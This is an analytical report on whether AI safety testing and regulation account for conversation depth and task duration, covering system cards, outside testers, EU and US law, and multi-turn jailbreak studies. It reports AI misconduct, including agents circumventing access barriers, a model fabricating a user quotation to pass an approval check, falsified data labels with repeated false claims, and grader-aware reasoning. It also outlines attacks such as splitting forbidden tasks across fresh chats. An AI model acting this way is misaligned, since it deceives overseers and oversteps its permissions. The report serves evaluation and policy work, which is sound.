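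OpenAI could still break these data down by depth, because it has the earlier conversations and could sort the tasks by the length of those conversations. The severe flags are too rare for this. If the tasks were split into four equal groups, each would have only eight or nine of Astra's severe flags, and chance alone could produce a trend. Milder flags are plentiful, since Astra received a flag at severity 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks, or about 7,400.

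Longer sessions may involve harder work, so a higher flag rate in them would not prove that length was the cause. Because Astra and Sol worked from identical histories, OpenAI could report whether Astra's advantage over Sol was as large after a long history as after a short one. That would be useful to know even if the cause were not fully explained.

Imperfect realism also limits this evidence. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real trajectory out of a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness made little difference, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags.

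### Other results from agent runs

Several of OpenAI's other agent tests begin in the middle of a task. In one of them, the agent has just met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and OpenAI checks whether it looks for a way around. Astra did so in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Starting at the barrier means OpenAI doesn't have to simulate the earlier work, and barriers are a plausible source of trouble in long tasks. The result doesn't show whether an agent is more likely to look for a way around a barrier after ten hours of work than after ten minutes.

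Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, in which one model investigates another across many scenarios. The investigator can restart or rewind, so one session may contain dozens of separate conversations, and the number of sessions reveals little about how long those conversations are. Anthropic lists very long trajectories among the audit's blind spots, noting that a model may misbehave only after many turns of persuasion and that context compaction can change how it acts. The company simulates compaction but has "more limited coverage of long trajectories". Readers can learn more from this caveat than from the audit scores about how far the scores apply to long sessions.

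The clearest breakdown by length in Anthropic's card concerns what the company calls grader awareness. During reinforcement learning, when a model attempts tasks and earns a score, it sometimes reasons in writing about how its work will be graded even though the prompt doesn't mention grading. Anthropic had another model mark each training run that contained such reasoning, then split the runs at the median length and plotted the shorter and longer halves separately over the course of training, for agentic coding tasks and for other tasks.

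At the start of this stage, most of the longer coding runs contained reasoning about a grader. Anthropic identifies run length as one of two factors that significantly influenced the rate of such reasoning. Within each group, the rate then stayed fairly constant throughout training.

Anthropic split the runs by length for its own analysis because their typical length changed during training. If it had published only an overall rate, a shift toward longer runs could have looked like a change in the model's behavior. The same mistake is possible when a developer compares two products or two years of use. If people start having longer conversations, the overall failure rate may rise even though the model is as reliable as before at every depth. A breakdown by length guards against this mistake.

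It's still a coarse measure. A run counts if it mentions a grader even once, so longer runs would have a higher rate just because they have more chances to mention one. Longer tasks may also be harder or more obviously tests. And the behavior is not necessarily harmful, since Anthropic thinks that in most of these cases the model did not go on to exploit the grader.

Units are also a problem in reports from actual use. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic and found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model made up a quotation from the user to pass a check that required the user's approval. If a completion is a single output from the model, a long agent run could contain a thousand of them. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and incidents were independent, 9.5% of such runs would include at least one. The true share could be far lower, because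 0.01% is an upper limit and incidents may cluster in a few runs. But someone planning to leave agents working overnight needs a rate per run or per hour, which can't be derived from this figure.

Developers use hours when they describe what their models can achieve. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A buyer would reasonably want to know how often the models overstep their instructions in runs that long.

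### What outside testers state

Outside testers often report how long they worked, which readers can easily mistake for how long the model worked. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Without help from another model, the firm never got Fable 5.1 to produce a complete, working exploit. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and could not produce anything that an attacker could weaponize. These totals show the scale of the testing but not the length of the sessions, since 6,500 requests could be 6,500 short chats or 65 conversations of 100 requests each.

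In this case, the long conversation may not have been the best attack. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In ten, the testers divided a forbidden task into pieces that looked defensive or educational and never showed the model the overall goal. Four of the ten ended in an exploit, each time with help from a less capable model, and in one of the four the testers spread the pieces over fresh conversations. A table of results by session length would have recorded that attack as several short sessions in which the model behaved well. Developers that report by session length also have to consider users who deliberately keep their sessions short.

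The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In OpenAI's summary, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The summary doesn't report the number of steps in each sample. But one clear sentence in the instructions made a large difference, which supports those who want testers to vary the scenario before they vary the length.

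Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. A score that stops at the first failure would leave out this later behavior. OpenAI's account omits how often it happened and how many questions the testers asked. Apollo cautioned that the low failure rates were weak evidence because the testing period was short and the model was often aware of being tested.

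SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) presents its dates of access just as prominently. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

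This was a valuable finding, and it was unrelated to long sessions. Requiring longer tests would take time away from finding problems like this one, because a tester with 18 days and several versions of a model to test has to choose between covering more kinds of misuse and running fewer, longer conversations.

METR also helped test whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, does involve length, but it rates the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person, and doesn't measure misconduct during a run. Among consumer testers, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas, but this is a judgment of the product as a whole. Parents can act on that more easily than on a curve showing behavior by session length, although they can't learn from it whether an hour's chat is riskier than five minutes.

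### The newest cards and a comparison

The cards published since September appear to keep the same basic categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has sections on multi-turn jailbreaks and simulated mental health conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the mental health simulations but has no separate heading for multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, arranges its risk assessments by subject, such as biology and cybersecurity.

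Anthropic has started to address some of the blind spots it listed in September, including how models behave when a task is impossible without breaking the rules. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the November card by a writer who follows these documents closely, has a section heading for impossible tasks but none for very long trajectories. Headings are weak evidence of what a card's tables contain, but they suggest where the developer thought it had something new to report.

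These are the reporting habits of only two companies, and other developers may report differently. In the two academic studies, the researchers wanted to measure change over a conversation, so they recorded when each failure happened. The companies wanted to compare models and find weaknesses, and an overall score was usually enough for that.

In the table, "not stated" means the information is missing from the results described above or, for AISI, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, from the developer's summary of their work.

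| Disclosure | Single-turn scores | Multi-turn scores | Number of turns | Results by depth | Results by task duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | Yes | Yes, share of conversations | Not stated | No, reviewers' comments only | Grader awareness in training, shorter and longer halves |
| OpenAI, sensitive conversations addendum | One score per category, not separated by length | Not separated | Not stated | No | No |
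| OpenAI, GPT-Live card | Scores for two prompt sets, not separated by length | Not separated | Not stated | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | Fixed jailbreak prompts | Yes, by number of attempts or share of messages | Not stated | No | Not for the Codex simulation |
| AISI and Apollo Research on Astra | Not the focus | Share of simulated runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1 | Not the focus | Count of possible breaks | Total requests only | Not stated | Testers' total hours only |
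| Salmani and Lewis | Score at the start | Yes | About 100 messages | Yes | Not the focus |
| *TAF-MED* | Score after the first message | Yes | Three user messages | Yes | Not the focus |

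## What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act and the main AI laws of California and New York do not require developers to report results by conversation depth or task duration. Some of their broader duties could still require long tests in particular cases. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models comes closest, with a passing reference to "sufficiently long" test runs. The case that existing law also requires developers to report results at several depths is much weaker.

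### Two sets of duties in the EU

The Act treats high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. High-risk systems are products with a particular use, and they need a conformity assessment before sale. A general-purpose model is one that other companies may build into thousands of products. If it is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it and document the results, but it does not need a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold now under review.

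The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as employment, education and law enforcement but not companionship, so a chatbot isn't high-risk just because people confide in it. A rule that conformity assessments must break down results by session length would therefore apply to a system that interviews job applicants or grades students, but it wouldn't cover most of the conversations described in the lawsuits. For a general chatbot, the relevant duties are mostly those that apply to the model behind it.

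The two sets of duties also apply from different dates. High-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026 by demanding information, access to models or recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

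A law requiring reporting by session length could take effect sooner for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. There is still time to add such a requirement to the technical standards for high-risk systems before the first assessments are due.

### What a conformity assessment has to cover

The main testing duty is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Providers must test before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit that purpose. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and any likely harm to people under 18.

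If a system interviews job applicants by asking each of them 40 questions and scoring the answers, its intended purpose covers the whole interview. A provider probably couldn't show consistent performance by testing only the first question, so on a natural reading Article 9 requires tests that run the length of the interview.

The same provider could still meet the duty with one overall figure. Suppose the system scores 1% of answers wrongly in the first half of the interview and 5% in the second half, for an overall error rate of 3%. If the provider sets its threshold at 4%, the system passes. Applying that threshold to each half would instead require the provider to fix the system, because the second half would fail. Article 9 lets the provider choose either method, as long as the metric is appropriate.

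The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A lifecycle runs from a product's design to its retirement, so this is a weak basis for requiring consistency within a session. A system could perform identically in January and December and still get worse during every conversation. A later paragraph provides a better argument. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, in particular those that arise from their interaction with people, and an hour-long argument between a user and a chatbot is an obvious source of such errors.

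Article 15 also contains a rule on feedback loops, where a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Something similar happens in a chat, but the rule covers only systems that "continue to learn" after sale, and an ordinary chat model doesn't do that during a conversation. The rule more plausibly applies to a product that carries notes from one session to the next, although it is unclear from the text whether stored notes count as learning.

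The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the best support for disclosure. It requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that a buyer can expect, along with any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level. If the provider of the interview system knows that its scoring deteriorates after question 20, the provider has to tell the employers who use the system. It might do so in one sentence rather than a table, but employers would still learn about the problem.

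A provider that never looks for such an effect has less to disclose. It could still struggle to argue that the effect was unforeseeable, because OpenAI has publicly acknowledged weaker safeguards in long exchanges and researchers have measured declines under pressure. How much a provider of interview software should infer from studies of chatbots is debatable.

For the assessment, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to document its test procedures, the main characteristics of its test data and the metrics it used, and to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. The provider must also keep signed and dated test reports. None of the listed items concerns session length.

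Annex IV does require providers to break down accuracy in one way, by the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom they intend the system to be used. Lawmakers evidently saw that an average could hide poor results for some people, but they did not add a similar requirement for long sessions. Supporters of reporting by session length can still point out that the annex sets a minimum, and that a provider would have trouble explaining why a single average is appropriate for a system that people use for hours.

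Most providers assess their own systems, so no outside assessor asks about session length before the product goes on sale. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can extend outside assessment to more of the listed high-risk uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors. Under the Omnibus, the Commission may limit how far the Act applies where the law on toys or medical devices already has similar requirements for AI, so the rules for testing a talking toy could end up in toy law.

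### Duties for the most capable models

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Annex XI, on the same site, adds that the documentation must cover results, criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Neither text mentions turns, tokens or hours.

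The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers that sign it should assess and report systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the EU AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign, and has no official European standard to follow, must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

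The Code refers to length twice, both times in passing:

- Its definition of harmful manipulation covers models that become much better at persuasion and deception, "particularly through multi-turn interactions". This is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are weapons such as biological and chemical ones, loss of control, and cyberattacks.
- An appendix on resources requires computing budgets large enough for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs". It doesn't define "sufficiently long", and the phrase is about what testing teams need, not about what they should report.

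A developer would struggle to assess manipulation, as the Code describes it, with single prompts. The second reference seems to fit agents best, because testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may take many hours. An evaluation that stops when the money runs out would underestimate what the model can do.

The same appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods, though a narrow test can take less. The period covers designing, running and analyzing the tests, so it gives little guidance on the length of any one session, but it does suggest how much time serious testing takes. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio had about 15 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra, so neither had much room to add hundred-turn conversations.

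### Whether good testing implies long testing

The Code's general standards matter more than its two references to length. Evaluations must have external validity, meaning their results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluations must also match the context in which the model is expected to be used, and how skilled the people who might misuse it are at drawing out dangerous abilities.

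Read broadly, these words already require testing in long sessions where long sessions are normal. A ten-minute test is a poor proxy for an agent that people leave working overnight, and a tester who gives up after three messages hasn't matched an attacker who would keep pressing for a hundred. The Code also defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. Since researchers have run conversations of about a hundred messages, a developer can't defend shorter tests just because its competitors use them.

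On a narrow reading, the Code requires the developer to choose methods that suit the model and the risk, and session length is one consideration among many. Its examples of matching the use context are software scaffolding and tools, not the number of turns. It also gives question-and-answer sets as an example of an acceptable method. For a biological risk, 500 difficult questions from experts may reveal more than 50 long conversations. The Code also says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, so a developer has grounds to spend its testing budget on something other than long sessions.

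The broad reading is more convincing for manipulation, persistent jailbreaks and autonomous agents, because the interaction itself is part of the risk. It is less convincing as a demand that every safety test be long. Neither reading easily supports a duty to publish results by session length, since a test can be a good proxy for real use and still produce a single number.

Under the Code, a developer can show internal validity by using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance, controlling for confounding variables and changing parts of the test one at a time. The Code gives these methods as examples of good evidence and doesn't make any single one compulsory. To apply them to a claim that its model is equally safe in long sessions, a developer would need to compare similar requests at different points in a session.

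Salmani and Lewis write that the Act and the Code make evaluation part of systemic-risk assessment without explicitly addressing the limits of single-turn testing. The texts support this. The Code says that harm can develop over several turns, but it does not warn that a good single-turn score may fail to predict later behavior. Salmani and Lewis conclude that any benchmark a developer uses to show compliance should specify which real conditions of use it represents. The Code comes close to this by suggesting that developers document how a test environment differs from the real world. A sentence such as "these conversations had at most ten turns, and many users go further" would be enough.

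A bigger gap is that the Code doesn't include self-harm among the four risks that every signatory must assess. It does list public mental health among the examples that developers must draw on when they look for further systemic risks, so a developer could decide that self-harm in long conversations is a systemic risk and test it under the Code. If the developer decided that it isn't, even the broad reading of the testing standards wouldn't protect a distressed user.

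### What the regulator and the public receive

Before a signatory places a model on the market, it generally has to give the EU's AI Office a confidential Model Report, which is much fuller than anything the Code requires it to publish. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how scores compare "across the evaluation settings". If a developer tested the same scenario at 10 and 100 turns, those are arguably two settings, and the AI Office should see both results. A developer that tested only one length would have no comparison to report.

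The AI Office could also build its own breakdown by session length. A signatory must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five are too few, because if 10% of conversations went wrong, five random ones would still all be clean about 59% of the time (0.9^5). With several hundred complete transcripts, the office could mark the first failure in each and calculate the failure rate at each point in a conversation. It already has the power to request the transcripts, so it wouldn't need a new law, but it would need staff to grade them.

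The report must also state the conditions under which the developer's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For example, a developer could write that its case assumes sessions of under eight hours. If customers then started running the model for days, the developer would have to update the report. An update may also be necessary when new developments undermine the external validity of earlier tests. Strong evidence that a model's behavior worsens in sessions longer than those tested would seem to qualify, provided it also undermines the case for accepting a systemic risk.

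The public gets less information than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results. The signatory can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a detailed depth curve and tell the public only that it had tested long conversations.

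Outsiders may get better information from independent testers. Signatories must offer an adequate number of these testers free access to a model after release, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed. A developer normally can't delay publication of the testers' findings by more than 30 business days. A university group with this access could run its own hundred-turn tests and publish the results by conversation length, even if the developer doesn't report them that way.

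The Code handles conversation length better after something has gone wrong. A signatory must send an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death. Its later reports must describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including the inputs that contributed to the model's output. In a case like the one the Raine family alleges, doing this properly would be difficult without examining months of conversation. So a developer might give a regulator a detailed account of one failure over a long conversation without ever having had to measure how often such failures happen.

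### Where technical standards could add detail

EU lawmakers left many of the specifics to harmonised standards, technical documents that the Commission requests from European standards bodies. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) said the standards for high-risk systems were still to come, and listed preparing them as one use of the extra time before the rules apply.

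Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards in a joint committee. Its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is a more natural place for rules on session length. A short, useful clause could require a provider to state the longest session it expects, test to that length, and report separate results for early and late parts of the session. If a harmonised standard included this clause, a provider could still ignore it but would lose the presumption of conformity on that point.

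International standards are voluntary and more general. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how organizations should manage their AI work, and companies can be certified against it. It requires them to decide what to measure and how, and to define the criteria for testing their systems, but it doesn't set a test length or a margin of error. Certification shows that a company has a process for choosing its tests, but those tests may cover only the first reply.

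The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. Part 2, a technical specification published in 2025, adapts software testing methods to AI systems. ISO and IEC have also worked on parts covering systems that generate text from prompts, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. These later parts are more relevant to session length, because conventional software tests usually begin from a known state, while a chatbot's fiftieth reply depends on the 49 before it.

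The most relevant definition of reliability comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023: the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". Engineers rate pumps in the same way, since a claim that a pump is 99% reliable means little without the number of operating hours. The framework also advises developers to test under conditions like those of deployment, document how far their results generalize, and report measures of uncertainty.

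Under the definition, a developer who claims a chatbot is 99% reliable would also have to state the interval, such as one reply or a conversation of 50 replies. The framework doesn't specify which interval to use, and developers may ignore the framework without penalty.

NIST has been developing more detailed guidance in its AI 800 series. The second draft of AI 800-1, from January 2025, covers the misuse of powerful models, and a January 2026 draft of AI 800-2 covers how to design, run and report automated benchmarks. AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers statistical uncertainty and distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of test questions from its likely accuracy on the wider range of questions the set represents. The same distinction applies to long conversations. A result from 50 conversations on one subject may be precise for those 50 but be very weak evidence of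 how people in general use the product.

The July 2026 best-practice document from an international network of government AI testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), is one document that could eventually help define the "standardised protocols" in Article 55. It explains how to choose an evaluation, design its protocol, draw out the model's abilities and debug the test. It covers only automated evaluations, but these include the simulated conversations that most long tests depend on. If a future edition called for evaluators to report the number of turns, developers and regulators in several countries would have a common rule to cite.

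### American laws on the most capable models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of that risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators.

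The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or formats, so a single overall score is acceptable. But it requires the framework to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If NIST or ISO recommended reporting results by session length, a developer would have to take account of that recommendation or publish a framework that conspicuously omits it.

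SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition could cover an agent that causes harm on that scale in the twentieth hour of a task, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages one person to harm himself, however long the conversation.

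New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, focuses on large-scale harm and doesn't require developers to report results by session depth or duration. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

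### Rules that treat long use as a hazard

Companion-chatbot laws do include time-based requirements. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated interactions. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default send a reminder at least every three hours of continuing interaction. The reminder must suggest a break and make clear that the chatbot isn't human. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice to both adults and children at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that.

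In December 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would require human-like interactive AI services to show a pop-up or similar prompt after two hours of continuous use. Services above a certain size would also have to undergo a security assessment that covers, among other topics, how long people use the service.

These rules treat long use as a hazard to the user, who may lose track of time, become dependent on the chatbot or forget that it isn't a person. They don't address whether the chatbot itself behaves differently by the time the reminder appears. At the pace of the hypothetical evening chat described earlier (200 turns in five hours), a three-hour reminder would appear after about 120 turns and a two-hour prompt after about 80. By about that depth, the models in Salmani and Lewis's tests had become much less safe under pressure. Models may do much better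 in ordinary chats, but nobody has to check before choosing the interval, and an operator that does check doesn't have to publish the results.

A reminder shown only on the user's screen doesn't change the model's input, so any harmful pattern in the earlier messages is still there when the user returns. The operator could also add the reminder to the model's input or start a new conversation after the break, but the laws don't require either.

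"Continuing interaction" is hard to apply too. Someone might talk for 90 minutes, eat dinner for half an hour and then talk for another two hours. If the break resets the clock, this person gets no three-hour reminder, even though the conversation contains three and a half hours of messages. A reminder based on message count would still appear.

Both American laws also require operators to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. In California, operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. This count is useful, but it leaves out conversations where a referral should have happened and didn't, and it doesn't show when in a conversation each referral came. An operator whose chatbot reliably refers people in the first ten minutes but rarely in the third hour could still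 report a high total.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish evidence about their models, but only for large-scale harms. The companion laws, which cover individuals who talk to a chatbot for hours, rely on warnings and protocols instead. The smallest change that would combine the two approaches is to require companion operators to test their crisis protocol at the same intervals as their break reminders and publish the results.

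The following table compares the main instruments. The China row refers to the December 2025 draft.

| Instrument | Legal force | What must be tested | What must be published | Any mention of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Consistent performance for the intended purpose | No full test report; accuracy levels go to business users | "Throughout their lifecycle", not within a session |
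| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding since August 2025 | Systemic risks, with state-of-the-art methods | No full results; documentation goes to authorities | None |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, a way to show compliance | Four specified risks and any others identified | Summary of the Model Report, where necessary | "Multi-turn interactions" and "sufficiently long" runs |
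| CEN-CENELEC standards | Voluntary, with presumption of conformity once officially listed | Depends on the final texts | Depends on the final texts | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, certifiable | Whatever the organization's own criteria require | Nothing | No set test length |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Voluntary | Guidance on AI testing | Nothing | No legal duty to test by length |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Advice to test under conditions like deployment | Nothing | Reliability "for a given time interval" |
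| NIST AI 800 series | Voluntary, partly in draft | Advice on misuse, benchmarks and statistics | Nothing | No legal duty to test by length |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | Framework and summary of results | None for tests |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Large-scale risks, by the developer's own methods | Safety framework and model information | None for tests |
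| California SB 243 | Binding since January 2026 | No test of behavior by depth | Crisis protocol | Reminder every three hours for known minors |
| New York companion law | Binding since November 2025 | No test of behavior by depth | Notices to users | Notice every three hours |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Proposed as binding rules | Security assessment for larger services | No results by depth | Prompt after two hours; length of use in the assessment |

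## Whether chat models become less safe as conversations lengthen

Small open models become much less safe in long conversations when a user keeps pressing them for harmful help. In the broadest outside test, most closed commercial models also failed more often against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. It is much harder to show that conversation length itself is the cause. When researchers add neutral text of a set length, some models refuse less, some refuse more and some barely change.

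### Four explanations for late failures

A chatbot that declines a dangerous request in its first reply but complies in its fiftieth may simply have had more chances to fail. Even if the risk stays at 1% per reply, about two in five conversations will include a failure by the fiftieth reply.

The amount of text in a long conversation could also weaken the effect of safety instructions. A model weights each part of its input through a process called attention. A system prompt instruction to refer suicidal users to a crisis line might get a lot of weight when 200 tokens of chat follow it, and much less when 50,000 do.

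The model's own earlier replies may also contribute. If it gave a partial answer at turn 20, that answer is still in the input at turn 50 and works like an example to follow. Or the user may be pushing harder by then, with a message that would have succeeded at any point in the conversation.

The explanations call for different remedies. Starting a new chat clears away the long text and the old concessions, but a model that fails at random will also fail in the new chat, and a determined user will bring the same pressure to it. Each explanation also has its own control, meaning a comparison that changes one factor and holds the others still:

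| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More chances to fail | Send the same request many times in fresh chats | About as many failures as in one conversation with the same number of replies |
| Attention spread over a longer text | Put the same final request after neutral text of equal length | More failures than when nothing comes before the request |
| Following earlier concessions | Keep the user's messages but replace the model's earlier replies | Fewer failures once the concessions are gone |
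| A user who pushes harder | Apply the same pressure in a few turns | Failures arrive as early as the pressure does |

More than one explanation can hold at once, because a user who notices a partial answer will often push on it.

### Three open models over a hundred turns

The most detailed evidence of a decline comes from Salmani and Lewis, who tested three models that anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation began with one of two fixed requests, for specialized medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request, so the user was never more capable than the model being tested. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

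Depth in this study counts messages from both speakers, starting at 0 with the opening request. The model's replies fall at odd depths, so depth 11 is its sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis explored every branch of a tree. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both kept branching down to depth 11. That gives 2,048 complete conversations per tree, and they grew ten trees for each model and prompt. A full tree to depth 101 would be impossibly large, so for long conversations they sampled single paths instead, 2,500 for each model and prompt. The table gives the share of replies that were safe:

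| Model and request | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Having more chances to fail wouldn't by itself produce this pattern, because the figures cover all the replies at a given depth, including those in conversations that had already gone wrong. A model with a steady, independent 10% risk of failure at every reply would score about 90% at both depth 1 and depth 101. Something about the conversation must have made the later replies worse.

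In every row, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total fall had happened by depth 11. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, the safe share shrank by about 13% per reply up to the sixth reply and by only about 1% per reply after that. A six-reply test would have measured most of the fall, but not how much further safety declines in longer conversations.

The simulated user did not obviously push harder as the conversation went on. Llama Guard also labeled the user's messages, and it rated a growing share of them safe. After about depth 30 to 40, that share stayed near or above half for much of the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis think that earlier requests and concessions, which remain in the input, may be influencing the later replies. But they acknowledge that a message can look harmless to a classifier and still pursue a harmful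 goal, and they don't claim that length alone causes the decline.

With 2,500 conversations per row, the study measures quite precisely how three models handle two particular requests, but it can't show how they would handle other requests. Each first-reply figure for the short conversations is based on only 20 replies (two from each of ten trees), so 85% means 17 out of 20.

All the results also depend on one automatic classifier, which might mark a reply at the end of a long harmful conversation as unsafe when a person wouldn't. As an initial check, Salmani and Lewis compared scoring with and without the earlier conversation, but they left human review to future work.

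### How much repeated attempts explain

A user can get a harmful answer from some models just by asking again in a new chat. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B received each of 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings, which varied the random seed and how random the model's word choices were. Across all responses, it refused 83.1% of the time, complied partly 10.9% of the time and complied fully 5.9% of the time. Its decision among these three changed at least once for 32% of the prompts, though some of those changes were only between refusing and partly complying. A different judge model put the share of unstable prompts at 27.3%. Still, a 20-turn test of this model would record some failures even if the conversation had no effect.

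*SEMA-Auto* (2026), a study of automated attacks, concludes from this that if a tester counts an attack as successful when any of its N turns works, it should be compared with N separate single-turn attempts. A multi-turn attack that succeeds less often than those attempts is weaker than just trying again. The study avoids the problem by scoring only the final turn.

That method is sensible for comparing attacks, but it is a poor way to report safety to the public. A user who gets dangerous advice at turn 12 still has it if the model declines at turn 13. A safety disclosure would be better if it counted every failure and published the result of an equal number of fresh attempts alongside that count.

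Limits on turns and retries can also change which attack appears strongest. When Zhang and colleagues gave five multi-turn attacks the same limits, some lost much of their advantage. The choice of judge changed the results substantially too, because judges disagreed about whether partial progress counted as success. Two developers could therefore publish quite different multi-turn scores for equally safe models.

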